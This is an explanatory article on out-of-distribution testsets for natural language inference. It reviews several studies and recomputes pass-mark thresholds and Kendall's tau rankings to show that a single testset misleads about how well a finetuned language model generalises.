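# Why one out-of-distribution testset misleads about a finetuned language model's generalisation, and how to use several

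## What is an out-of-distribution testset, and what is a score on one taken to show?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) testset is a set of labelled examples of the task a model was trained on, but the examples come from a different source than the training data or were built differently. Researchers use it to test whether a language model has learned the task or only the regularities of one dataset. Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), partly because few other tasks have so many testsets from different teams.

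In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral about it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field," with a hypothesis for each label.

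- "There are animals outdoors" has to be true if the premise is, so the label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true and might not, so the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment, so the label is contradiction.

Most current NLI models start as a pretrained language model, a network already trained on a large body of general text. Finetuning trains that network further on examples of one task. Researchers hold back part of the finetuning dataset and score the finished model on it to get the in-domain accuracy. The held-back examples are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training examples and share their quirks. An OOD testset is meant to be free of those quirks.

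### The eight datasets

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared eight English datasets used throughout this literature. They finetuned models on two of them, SNLI and MNLI, and also used each as an OOD testset for models finetuned on the other.

SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of Flickr photographs. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, one per label for each caption, without seeing the photograph. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs collected by nearly the same procedure, but with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone calls. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data,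 which allows a mild test of generalisation within the corpus. ESIM, a neural model without pretraining on general text, scored 72.3% on the genres it had trained on and 72.1% on the others, so new subject matter alone made almost no difference, at least for that model.

Boglioni and colleagues class three more datasets as standard, meaning that they sample an ordinary kind of inference. One of them is SciTail, for which Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018, *SCITAIL*) turned science exam questions and their correct answers into hypotheses, and paired each with sentences a search engine found on the web. For example, the hypothesis "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes" is paired with a sentence about hollow tubes in wood, which entails it, and with a sentence about inserting cut stems into tubing, which does not. SciTail has 27,000 pairs and only two labels,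 entails and neutral.

RTE and WNLI are both part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks. RTE pools data from four earlier entailment competitions, with text from news and Wikipedia, and reduces the labels to entailment and not entailment. WNLI takes sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and replaces the pronoun with each candidate. Given "The jar would not fit in the box because it was too wide", a model should accept "The jar was too wide" as entailed and reject "The box was too wide". WNLI is unusual among the standard sets because the original pronoun puzzles were designed to defeat simple statistical methods.

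The remaining three are challenge sets, which are designed to make models fail. A common method is to use examples where a shortcut fails. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is meant to test. For example, the word "not" appears often in contradictions in NLI training sets, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

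*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a testset of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates to detect three shortcuts that involve word overlap.

ANLI collects examples that fooled specific models, rather than testing for a particular shortcut. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave paid writers a short passage and a target label, and asked them for a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong. Other people then checked that the label was right. The team ran three rounds, each against a stronger model, and put only confirmed model errors in the test sets. The first round used a model based on BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, and that model therefore scores 0% on the round's test set. How hard ANLI is for a given model depends partly on how similar its weaknesses are to those of the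 BERT and RoBERTa models the writers were trying to fool.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS to test paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. They paired sentences from Quora and Wikipedia with others that use almost the same words, which they made by swapping words or by translating into German and back. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but are not paraphrases. To use PAWS for NLI, a researcher has to convert it, most simply by treating one sentence as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, then labelling paraphrases as entailment and non-paraphrases as non-entailment. This conversion is imperfect because entailment can hold in only one direction. "A black dog barked" entails "A dog barked", but the two are not paraphrases.

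Accuracy on any of these sets should be compared with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing. Chance is 33% with three equally frequent labels and 50% with two. When the labels are uneven, a model can exceed these levels by always giving the most common label. Always answering "not entailment" gives 65% on the WNLI test set, and always answering "neutral" gives about 60% on SciTail. The WNLI test set also has only 146 examples, so one answer changes the score by 0.7 percentage points.

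Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral examples to make the eight sets comparable, and they give 50% as the chance level for all eight. They do not explain how they treated SciTail, whose only labels are entailment and neutral.

### Three shortcuts that cost almost nothing on MNLI

The shortcuts behind HANS are rules of thumb about when to answer "entailment". McCoy and colleagues call them heuristics, and define them as follows:

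- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. The rule wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

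The rules are nested. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap.

A model can pick up rules this crude and still do well on MNLI because the rules are usually right on the training pairs they apply to. McCoy and colleagues counted these pairs. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right about 89% of the time. The subsequence rule is right for 1,274 and wrong for 72, and the constituent rule is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58, which is about 95% right in both cases.

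The absolute numbers matter as much as the ratio. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, and the 261 counterexamples are less than a tenth of one percent of them. If the held-out examples have a similar make-up, a model that always followed the overlap rule and got everything else right would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of in-domain accuracy. The rules cover well under 1% of the pairs, so following them can't produce a high MNLI score either, and the score doesn't show whether a model follows them. The 261 counterexamples are also weaker evidence than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

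The rules give the right answer for half the pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that always follows the rules answers "entailment" for every pair and scores 50%, about the same as guessing, but its accuracy is 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The four models that McCoy and colleagues finetuned or trained on MNLI came close to this pattern, with accuracies under 10% on most of the cases where the rules fail. Anyone reading a HANS score therefore needs to see the accuracy on each half.

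### From one score to a claim of generalisation

Suppose a model does well on a testset like this. Boglioni and colleagues describe what researchers typically conclude: the model has found a good solution to the task and does not depend on spurious features. Written out in full, with the expectation about new data that usually goes with it, the reasoning is:

1. The model scores well on an OOD testset.
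2. So it does not rely on shortcuts.
3. So it has learned the task.
4. So it will do well on other new data.

The score itself is an observation. Each "so" after it needs support that a single testset cannot give.

A good score can be evidence that a model avoids a shortcut only if that shortcut gives wrong answers on the testset. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around sentence structure, so a good HANS score is hardly evidence about whether a model answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Standard testsets, by contrast, may share shortcuts with the training data. Nie and colleagues point to earlier findings that NLI models can exploit patterns in the hypothesis while ignoring the premise. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI to very similar instructions, and may well have left some of the same patterns in both. A model finetuned on MNLI could then use those patterns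 to score well on SNLI.

A model that avoids known shortcuts has not necessarily learned the task. It might parse every HANS template correctly and still lack other things that NLI requires. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) lists MNLI examples that all 100 of its finetuned copies of BERT got wrong. One depends on knowing roughly how long a forearm is, and another on counting to three. HANS would not reveal either gap, because its sentences are about people such as actors, doctors and judges seeing, paying and visiting one another.

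The prediction about other new data is the most ambitious part, and usually the one people care about. Data can differ from a training set in many ways. Exam questions differ from photo captions in vocabulary and sentence length, HANS differs in syntax, and ANLI differs in whatever ways its writers thought of. Boglioni and colleagues see no *a priori* reason why success under one such change should carry over to another. Datasets also differ in what they count as a contradiction, so the task itself varies slightly between them.

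A single score still supports a claim about data of the kind in that testset. A bad score is often more informative than a good one, because near-zero accuracy on simple sentences is enough to refute the claim that a model has mastered NLI, while no single good score could establish it. Models that pass one testset may generally pass the others, but this has to be measured. If they do, inferring general performance from one score would work reasonably well in practice, even though the inference isn't logically valid.

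### An early check across benchmarks

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) made one of the first systematic attempts to test NLI models out of distribution. They took six models that were strong at the time, trained them on SNLI, MNLI or both, and tested them on a benchmark they had not trained on. Besides SNLI and MNLI, they used SICK, a set of 9,840 sentence pairs that its makers generated automatically from image and video captions. All three datasets have the same three labels.

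Accuracy fell in every combination, by between 3.6 and 33.7 points and by 24.9 on average. The accuracies of two of the six models show how much the results depended on the choice of testset. The two are BiLSTM-max, a simple network that encodes each sentence separately, and BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT.

| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM-max | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI (in-domain) | 86.1% | 90.4% |
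| SNLI | MNLI | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 56.9% |
| MNLI | MNLI (in-domain) | 73.1% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | SICK | 54.1% | 55.0% |

When BERT is finetuned on MNLI, its score drops by 3.6 points on SNLI and by 29 points on SICK. A researcher whose only OOD testset was SNLI would have reported that the model generalises, while one who used only SICK would have reported the opposite. The choice of testset also affects how models compare. BERT leads BiLSTM-max by 16.6 points on SNLI but by 0.9 on SICK.

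The drop in score also depends on which dataset the model was trained on. BERT's score fell by 3.6 points when it was trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, but by 14.9 points when it was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to MNLI's range of genres, which prepares a model for SNLI's plain captions better than training on captions prepares it for other genres. Two datasets therefore can't be called "close" without saying which one the model was trained on.

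These models date from 2018, and their absolute scores are only of historical interest. Some of the drop on SICK probably has little to do with the models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked through a sample of the errors and noticed that SICK's labels seem to follow a narrower, more strictly logical notion of contradiction than SNLI's. In one pair, a child runs over fallen leaves in the premise and lies on a leaf-covered road in the hypothesis. BERT predicted "contradiction", as an SNLI annotator might have, but SICK's label is "neutral".

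## Is any testset hard for every model, and does any model pass them all?

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that no OOD testset is hard for all the models they tested, and that every model does badly on at least one. They tested each model on seven testsets, using newer models than Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did. Their December 2025 preprint covered seven models, and the version published in July 2026 added an eighth.

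### Finetuning on 128 examples

The eight models come from three families. OPT, which Meta released in 2022, appears with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, appears with 7, 13 and 32 billion. SmolLM 3B, which Hugging Face released in 2025, was added in the published version.

The team finetuned each model on a tiny sample of either MNLI or SNLI (128, 64 or 32 examples), using two techniques that suit small samples.

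Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ordinary finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536.

Pattern-based finetuning turns NLI into next-word prediction, which is what the model did in pretraining. The input is the premise, "Question:", the hypothesis and then "Yes or No?", and the model learns to continue with "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. The usual alternative is to add a new output layer with random starting weights. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this can distort what a model learned in pretraining and make it generalise worse. The scores they report might therefore have been lower with a new output layer.

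Removing the neutral examples made the datasets more comparable, but RTE, WNLI and HANS still contain some, because their label "not entailment" covers both neutral pairs and contradictions and so can't be used to separate them. For example, the HANS pair "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced" is neutral, since the actor may or may not have danced. A model finetuned only on entailments and contradictions hasn't been trained to answer "No" to neutral pairs. Some of the low scores on these sets may come from that rather than from a shortcut.

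The team ran each finetuning three times. During each run they saved checkpoints (copies of the model at successive steps), and they reported results for the one with the highest in-domain accuracy. A developer with no labelled data from the setting where the model will be used would do roughly the same.

### The scores

The two tables show percent accuracy after finetuning on 128 examples, averaged over the three runs. Chance is 50% throughout. The last column has each model's lowest OOD score, and the last row has the highest score on each testset.

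Finetuned on MNLI:

| Model | MNLI (in-domain) | SNLI | WNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | PAWS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7 | 83.7 | 50.7 | 70.7 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| OPT 13B | 87.3 | 83.9 | 50.9 | 71.3 | 67.9 | 57.0 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| OPT 30B | 89.0 | 86.8 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
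| OLMo2 7B | 75.1 | 67.1 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 53.7 |
| SmolLM 3B | 93.7 | 94.8 | 57.7 | 52.6 | 68.4 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 52.6 |
| Best | 93.7 | 94.8 | 68.2 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 68.7 | |

Finetuned on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI | WNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | PAWS | Lowest |
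|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 50.4 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 | 78.2 | 52.2 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| OPT 13B | 95.3 | 82.0 | 49.9 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 51.8 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 52.0 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 64.6 | 56.3 |
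| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| SmolLM 3B | 97.3 | 90.5 | 66.0 | 62.6 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 |
| Best | 98.0 | 90.5 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 76.3 | |

As with BERT on SNLI and SICK, how well a model seems to generalise depends on the testset. After finetuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS. OLMo2 32B, finetuned on MNLI, scores higher on PAWS (66.9%) than on SciTail (53.7%), so PAWS isn't the hardest testset for every model.

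Models from the same family are weak on the same testsets. All four OPT models score within four points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, whichever corpus they were finetuned on, but between 65.8% and 76.8% on SciTail. OLMo2 and SmolLM score between 52.6% and 62.6% on SciTail. SmolLM has the highest in-domain accuracy of any model finetuned on MNLI, but it is barely above chance on SciTail.

The good scores may overstate how well the models generalise, because these testsets have been public for years and the models may have been trained on them during pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting this. The results were inconclusive in most cases, but they saw no sign that the models had memorised the testsets outright.

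### What counts as passing?

Boglioni and colleagues don't say what accuracy counts as generalising successfully, and their conclusion holds only for some thresholds. Suppose a model passes a testset if its accuracy is at least m.

- Every testset has a model that passes it if m is no higher than the smallest OOD number in the "Best" row.
- Every model fails some testset if m is higher than the largest number in the "Lowest" column.

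The conclusion holds only if both are true, so m must lie between those two numbers. The arithmetic below uses the published tables, and the paper does not report its result.

With SNLI training, the mark m must be above 62.6% (SmolLM's score on SciTail) and at most 65.4% (the best score on ANLI). With MNLI training, it must be above 53.7% (OLMo2 32B's score on SciTail) and at most 63.4% (the best score on HANS). A single mark works for both training sets only if it is above 62.6% and at most 63.4%.

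| Pass mark | SNLI training: sets that no model passes | SNLI training: models that pass all seven | MNLI training: sets that no model passes | MNLI training: models that pass all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | none | OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 32B, SmolLM | none | none |
| 60% | none | OLMo2 32B, SmolLM | none | none |
| 63% | none | none | none | none |
| 65% | none | none | HANS | none |
| 70% | HANS, ANLI | none | WNLI, HANS, ANLI, PAWS | none |
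| 80% | all but MNLI | none | all but SNLI | none |

A window of 0.8 points is too narrow to rely on, because SmolLM's score on SciTail, which sets the lower end, has a spread of 4.4 points across its three runs.

The window also depends heavily on SciTail, and it is unclear how the team treated that testset's labels. Without SciTail, the SNLI-trained OLMo2 32B has its lowest score on ANLI, 65.4%, which is also the best ANLI score of any SNLI-trained model. It therefore passes every testset if the mark is 65.4% or below, and no SNLI-trained model passes ANLI if the mark is higher. So with SNLI training and the remaining six testsets, the conclusion doesn't hold at any mark.

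The claim that no testset is hard for all models depends on a pass mark of 63%, which few people would accept for a model they meant to use. The task has two labels, so a model that just reaches this mark gets 37% of the pairs wrong, when flipping a coin would get 50% wrong. At 70%, which is still not demanding, HANS and ANLI are hard for every model under both kinds of training. The claim that every model fails at least one testset is much safer, because it holds at any mark above 62.6%. It also matters more to anyone who tests on a single set.

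Whether a testset is hard for every model also depends on which models are in the table. In the preprint by Boglioni and colleagues, which did not include SmolLM, the best PAWS score after SNLI training was 69.6%, so with a pass mark of 70%, PAWS would have counted as hard for every model. It no longer does, because SmolLM scored 76.3%. Adding a model can only shorten the list of testsets that every model fails. Similarly, the list of models that pass everything can only get shorter as testsets are added. Better models will probably pass the hard testsets one by one, but a model that passes seven testsets could still fail an eighth.

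### Failing to generalise and failing to learn

A low OOD score can mean that a model learned the training task but could not apply it elsewhere, or that it never learned the task. OLMo2 13B is a clear case of the second. After finetuning on 128 MNLI examples, it gets only 61.2% on MNLI itself, so its OOD scores of 51% to 57% are hardly evidence about generalisation. Size can't explain the low MNLI score, because the 7B model from the same family reaches 75.1%. Leaving OLMo2 13B out changes none of the limits on the pass mark, since all of them come from stronger models.

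The runs with fewer examples help to separate the two kinds of failure. If a model scores badly on a testset only because it has not learned enough, its score there should rise along with its in-domain accuracy. These are the accuracies of two models finetuned on MNLI:

| Training examples | OPT 30B: MNLI | OPT 30B: SNLI | OPT 30B: PAWS | SmolLM: MNLI | SmolLM: SNLI | SmolLM: SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
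| 32 | 68.2 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 58.5 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| 64 | 82.9 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 53.8 |
| 128 | 89.0 | 86.8 | 48.6 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 52.6 |

Between 32 and 128 examples, OPT 30B gains 20.8 points in-domain and 26.3 on SNLI, but loses 4.3 on PAWS. SmolLM gains 35.2 points in-domain and 41.4 on SNLI, but loses 6.8 on SciTail. The losses may be noise, because the scores of the 32-example runs vary by more than four points on both PAWS and SciTail. Even so, OPT 30B shows no sign of improvement on PAWS, and SmolLM shows none on SciTail, so these are real failures to generalise. Both models learned to tell entailments from contradictions on MNLI, which helped them on SNLI but did not help OPT 30B on PAWS or SmolLM on SciTail.

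An OOD score should therefore always appear next to the same model's in-domain accuracy. With 32 examples, SmolLM scored 53.4% on SNLI but only 58.5% in-domain, on MNLI, so its low SNLI score does not by itself show a failure to generalise.

### An earlier survey with a stricter mark

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) asked which testsets were still worth using. They collected the combinations of training set and testset used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, and kept 101 combinations across several language tasks. They then finetuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and OPT. These models are now old, but no other study here covers as many testsets.

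They finetuned on the standard training sets, some of which have hundreds of thousands of examples, and kept the neutral label. Both choices differ from the few-example study and affect the scores. OPT 13B, which appears in both studies, gets 91.4% on SNLI when trained with all three labels and 95.3% after 128 examples without the neutral pairs, so the two-label task is evidently much easier.

Gupta and colleagues consider a combination no longer suitable for research on OOD robustness if at least one model scores over 90% in-domain and loses no more than 3 points on the OOD testset. Such a testset is saturated, meaning that good models do about as well on it as in-domain, so it no longer exposes failures. By this rule, 14 of the 101 combinations were saturated, mostly in NLI and in sentiment classification, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. One was MNLI with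 SNLI as the testset, where T5-11B scored 91.5% in-domain and 90.2% on SNLI.

By the same rule, only one of the 14 combinations in the two large tables above is saturated. It is again MNLI with SNLI as the testset, because of SmolLM's scores of 93.7% and 94.8%. Two studies with different models and different amounts of training data therefore support the same conclusion, that one can learn very little about a model finetuned on MNLI from a good SNLI score.

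The rule has two conditions because a small drop doesn't show that a model generalises well if the model was poor to begin with. Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B without finetuning, giving it a few worked examples in its prompt. It got 45.9% on SNLI and 96.2% on a small diagnostic set about redundant information, but this 50-point "gain" isn't evidence of robust learning.

For challenge sets they looked only at models with at least 85% in-domain, and reported the best score that any of these models reached:

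| Challenge set | Best score |
|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | 97.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9% |

Some testsets were hard for all of these models. The best score on the third round of ANLI was under 50%, where chance is 33%. On PAWS-QQP, the part of PAWS with questions from Quora, the best score was about what coin flips would give. Gupta and colleagues used models finetuned on paraphrase detection, so they didn't need to convert PAWS, and the models still failed. This answers a possible objection to the tables of Boglioni and colleagues, that PAWS was hard only because they had to convert it from paraphrase detection to NLI.

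In the newer study, OLMo2 32B gets 68.3% on ANLI after MNLI training, but with two labels instead of three. That is 18 points above chance, while the older 49.6% is 16 points above chance. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one doesn't separate ANLI's rounds, but neither suggests that models of this size have solved ANLI.

A testset can have both easy and hard parts. On HANS, the best model had almost no trouble with lexical overlap, but no model got much beyond 70% on the other two shortcuts. A single HANS accuracy, like those in the large tables, averages over all three. Breaking NLI, which tests simple inferences about word meaning, was built to be hard for models but no longer was. Gupta and colleagues found that once a challenge set stops being hard, models of various types and sizes do well on it.

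DNLI is difficult even though it wasn't designed to trick models. It is an ordinary NLI dataset whose sentences come from dialogue. Of the 19 models finetuned on SNLI, the one with the smallest drop went from 91.2% in-domain to 60.4% on DNLI. Gupta and colleagues recommend DNLI for future tests, and point out that GLUE-X, a benchmark for OOD evaluation, omits it but includes two testsets that MNLI-trained models had already mastered. Relying on GLUE-X for NLI would therefore have made models appear to generalise better than they do.

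The training data also affects which sets are hard. Gupta and colleagues finetuned T5-11B on WANLI, a dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together, and found that the model's accuracy on all three parts of HANS and on SNLI-hard stayed close to its in-domain accuracy. They take this as a sign that better training data is a promising route to robust models. They may be right, but the in-domain accuracy was only 78.3%, and it is easier to stay close to that than to 92%.

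## Do different testsets rank models in the same order?

In the results of Boglioni and colleagues, the model that comes out ahead on one testset often doesn't come out ahead on another. If the same model did better on both, a researcher who only has to choose between models could ignore most of the trouble with pass marks. It would not matter, for example, that scores are low on PAWS and high on SNLI.

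### Counting pairs of models

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of models, one checks whether the same model scores higher on both testsets. If C pairs come out in the same order and D pairs come out reversed, then for n models

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. τ is +1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are in the same order.

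The preprint by Boglioni and colleagues evaluates seven models, which makes 21 pairs. The table ranks them on three testsets after finetuning on 128 MNLI examples, with 1 as the best. The ranks and all the τ values for these models were calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | SciTail | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3 | 7 | 6 |
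| OPT 13B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| OPT 30B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OLMo2 7B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| OLMo2 13B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo2 32B | 7 | 1 | 1 |

It helps to count the pairs within each family separately from the pairs that mix the two.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | SciTail and PAWS: same order | SciTail and PAWS: reversed | ANLI and PAWS: same order | ANLI and PAWS: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OPT models | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
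| One OPT, one OLMo2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Two OLMo2 models | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 21 | 6 | 15 | 18 | 3 |

For SciTail and PAWS, τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. For ANLI and PAWS, it is (18 − 3)/21 = +0.71.

Every OPT model beats every OLMo2 model on SciTail and loses to all of them on PAWS. Someone who tested only on SciTail would therefore conclude that OPT models generalise better and pick OPT 30B, while someone who tested only on PAWS would conclude the opposite and pick OLMo2 32B, which came last on SciTail. The families swap places in the same way when the training data is SNLI, where τ for the two testsets is −0.33.

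The six pairs on which SciTail and PAWS agree are weak evidence of agreement. All six compare OPT models, and the four OPT models score between 46.3% and 48.6% on PAWS, which is below chance. A model at 48.6% has not learned more about paraphrases than one at 46.3%, so the order of the four means little. SciTail and PAWS disagree on all 15 other pairs, while ANLI and PAWS agree on 13 of them.

The −0.43 is also limited evidence, because two testsets that ranked seven models in unrelated orders would give a τ that low or lower about 12% of the time. (They would reach +0.71 only 1.5% of the time.) The 12 mixed pairs mostly repeat one finding, that OPT does well on SciTail and badly on PAWS while OLMo2 does the opposite. That is still enough to mislead anyone who chooses between the families using only one of the two testsets.

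### All 21 pairs of testsets

The same calculation for every pair of testsets gives these values of τ. WNLI has one tie, which counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

| | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| SciTail | | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.33 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| RTE | | | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| HANS | | | | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
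| ANLI | | | | | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| WNLI | | | | | | 0.86 |

The average is 0.27, which means that two testsets put about 63% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Some testsets rank the models almost identically. RTE and HANS disagree on only one pair of models, although RTE is an ordinary testset and HANS is a challenge set. WNLI and PAWS also agree closely, but the OPT models are near chance on both, so much of that agreement again comes from the gap between the model families.

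The preprint slightly overstates how stable the rankings are. It says a naive reader might think the results mostly robust, because OPT 30B trained on MNLI beats all the other models on most testsets. In its table, OPT 30B is first on three of the seven OOD testsets (SNLI, SciTail and RTE), and OLMo2 32B is first on the other four. Even counting the in-domain MNLI score, OPT 30B is first on only four out of eight. Boglioni and colleagues reject the naive reading because model size and in-domain accuracy affect all the scores, but the table gives that reading less support than they suggest even before correcting for either.

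### A larger comparison outside NLI

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, asked the same question about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Boglioni and colleagues describe this study as one of models finetuned for NLI, but it contains no NLI data. Three of its four datasets are for semantic parsing, in which a model translates a sentence into a formal expression such as a database query:

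- COGS pairs English sentences with logical formulas. A program generated the sentences from grammar rules.
- GeoQuery pairs questions that people wrote about geography with queries.
- Spider pairs human-written questions about many different databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language.

The remaining dataset, SCAN, pairs generated commands with the actions they call for. For instance, "turn left after jump twice" should produce two jumps and then a left turn.

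Researchers can split one dataset into training and test examples in several ways, each giving a different test. A length split trains on short examples and tests on longer ones. A template split tests on sentence patterns that are missing from the training data. A random split gives an ordinary in-domain test. Sun and colleagues used 18 splits in all, four of them random.

They compared six models. BART and T5 are pretrained language models. The other four are not pretrained: two LSTMs (an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word), a Transformer (the design behind current language models), and Neural-BTG, a parser built for compositional generalisation. They trained each model separately on each split's training set and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected output, apart from trivial differences such as spacing.

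The study is therefore closer to a test of whether researchers who each picked a different split would recommend the same kind of model. Unlike Boglioni and colleagues, it does not follow one finetuned model across several testsets.

Different testsets often rank models in different orders. T5 gets 95.0% on the SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump", and BART gets 0.4%. Even two splits of the same dataset can rank models differently. On Spider, BART is second of the six models on a split that tests new combinations of query parts, but last on the length split.

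Sun and colleagues summarise such comparisons with concurrence, a measure from earlier work on question answering. The concurrence of two testsets is the correlation between a group of models' scores on one testset and their scores on the other. Any kind of correlation can be used, and they chose Kendall's τ.

Two training runs of the same model on the same data give slightly different results, because the random seed changes things like the starting weights. Comparing each split with itself across seeds shows how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from this. The concurrence of a split with itself averaged 0.76, compared with 0.22 between different splits. This means that two rankings from the same split order about 88% of model pairs the same way, while two rankings from different splits do so for about 61%. Training noise therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, but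 much less than half.

In the question-answering work, a concurrence of at least 0.8 had counted as high. Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 because even the splits' concurrence with themselves fell below 0.8. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed the lower threshold.

Two of those ten pairs probably shouldn't count. They compare SCAN's template split with splits of Spider, and on that SCAN split T5 scores 34.3% while the other five approaches score between 0.0% and 1.1%. Most of the ranking therefore orders models that fail almost completely, as with the OPT models on PAWS. However, Sun and colleagues checked whether very low or very high scores distort concurrence in general, and found almost no correlation (0.026) between a pair's average accuracy and its concurrence.

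### Which splits agreed better?

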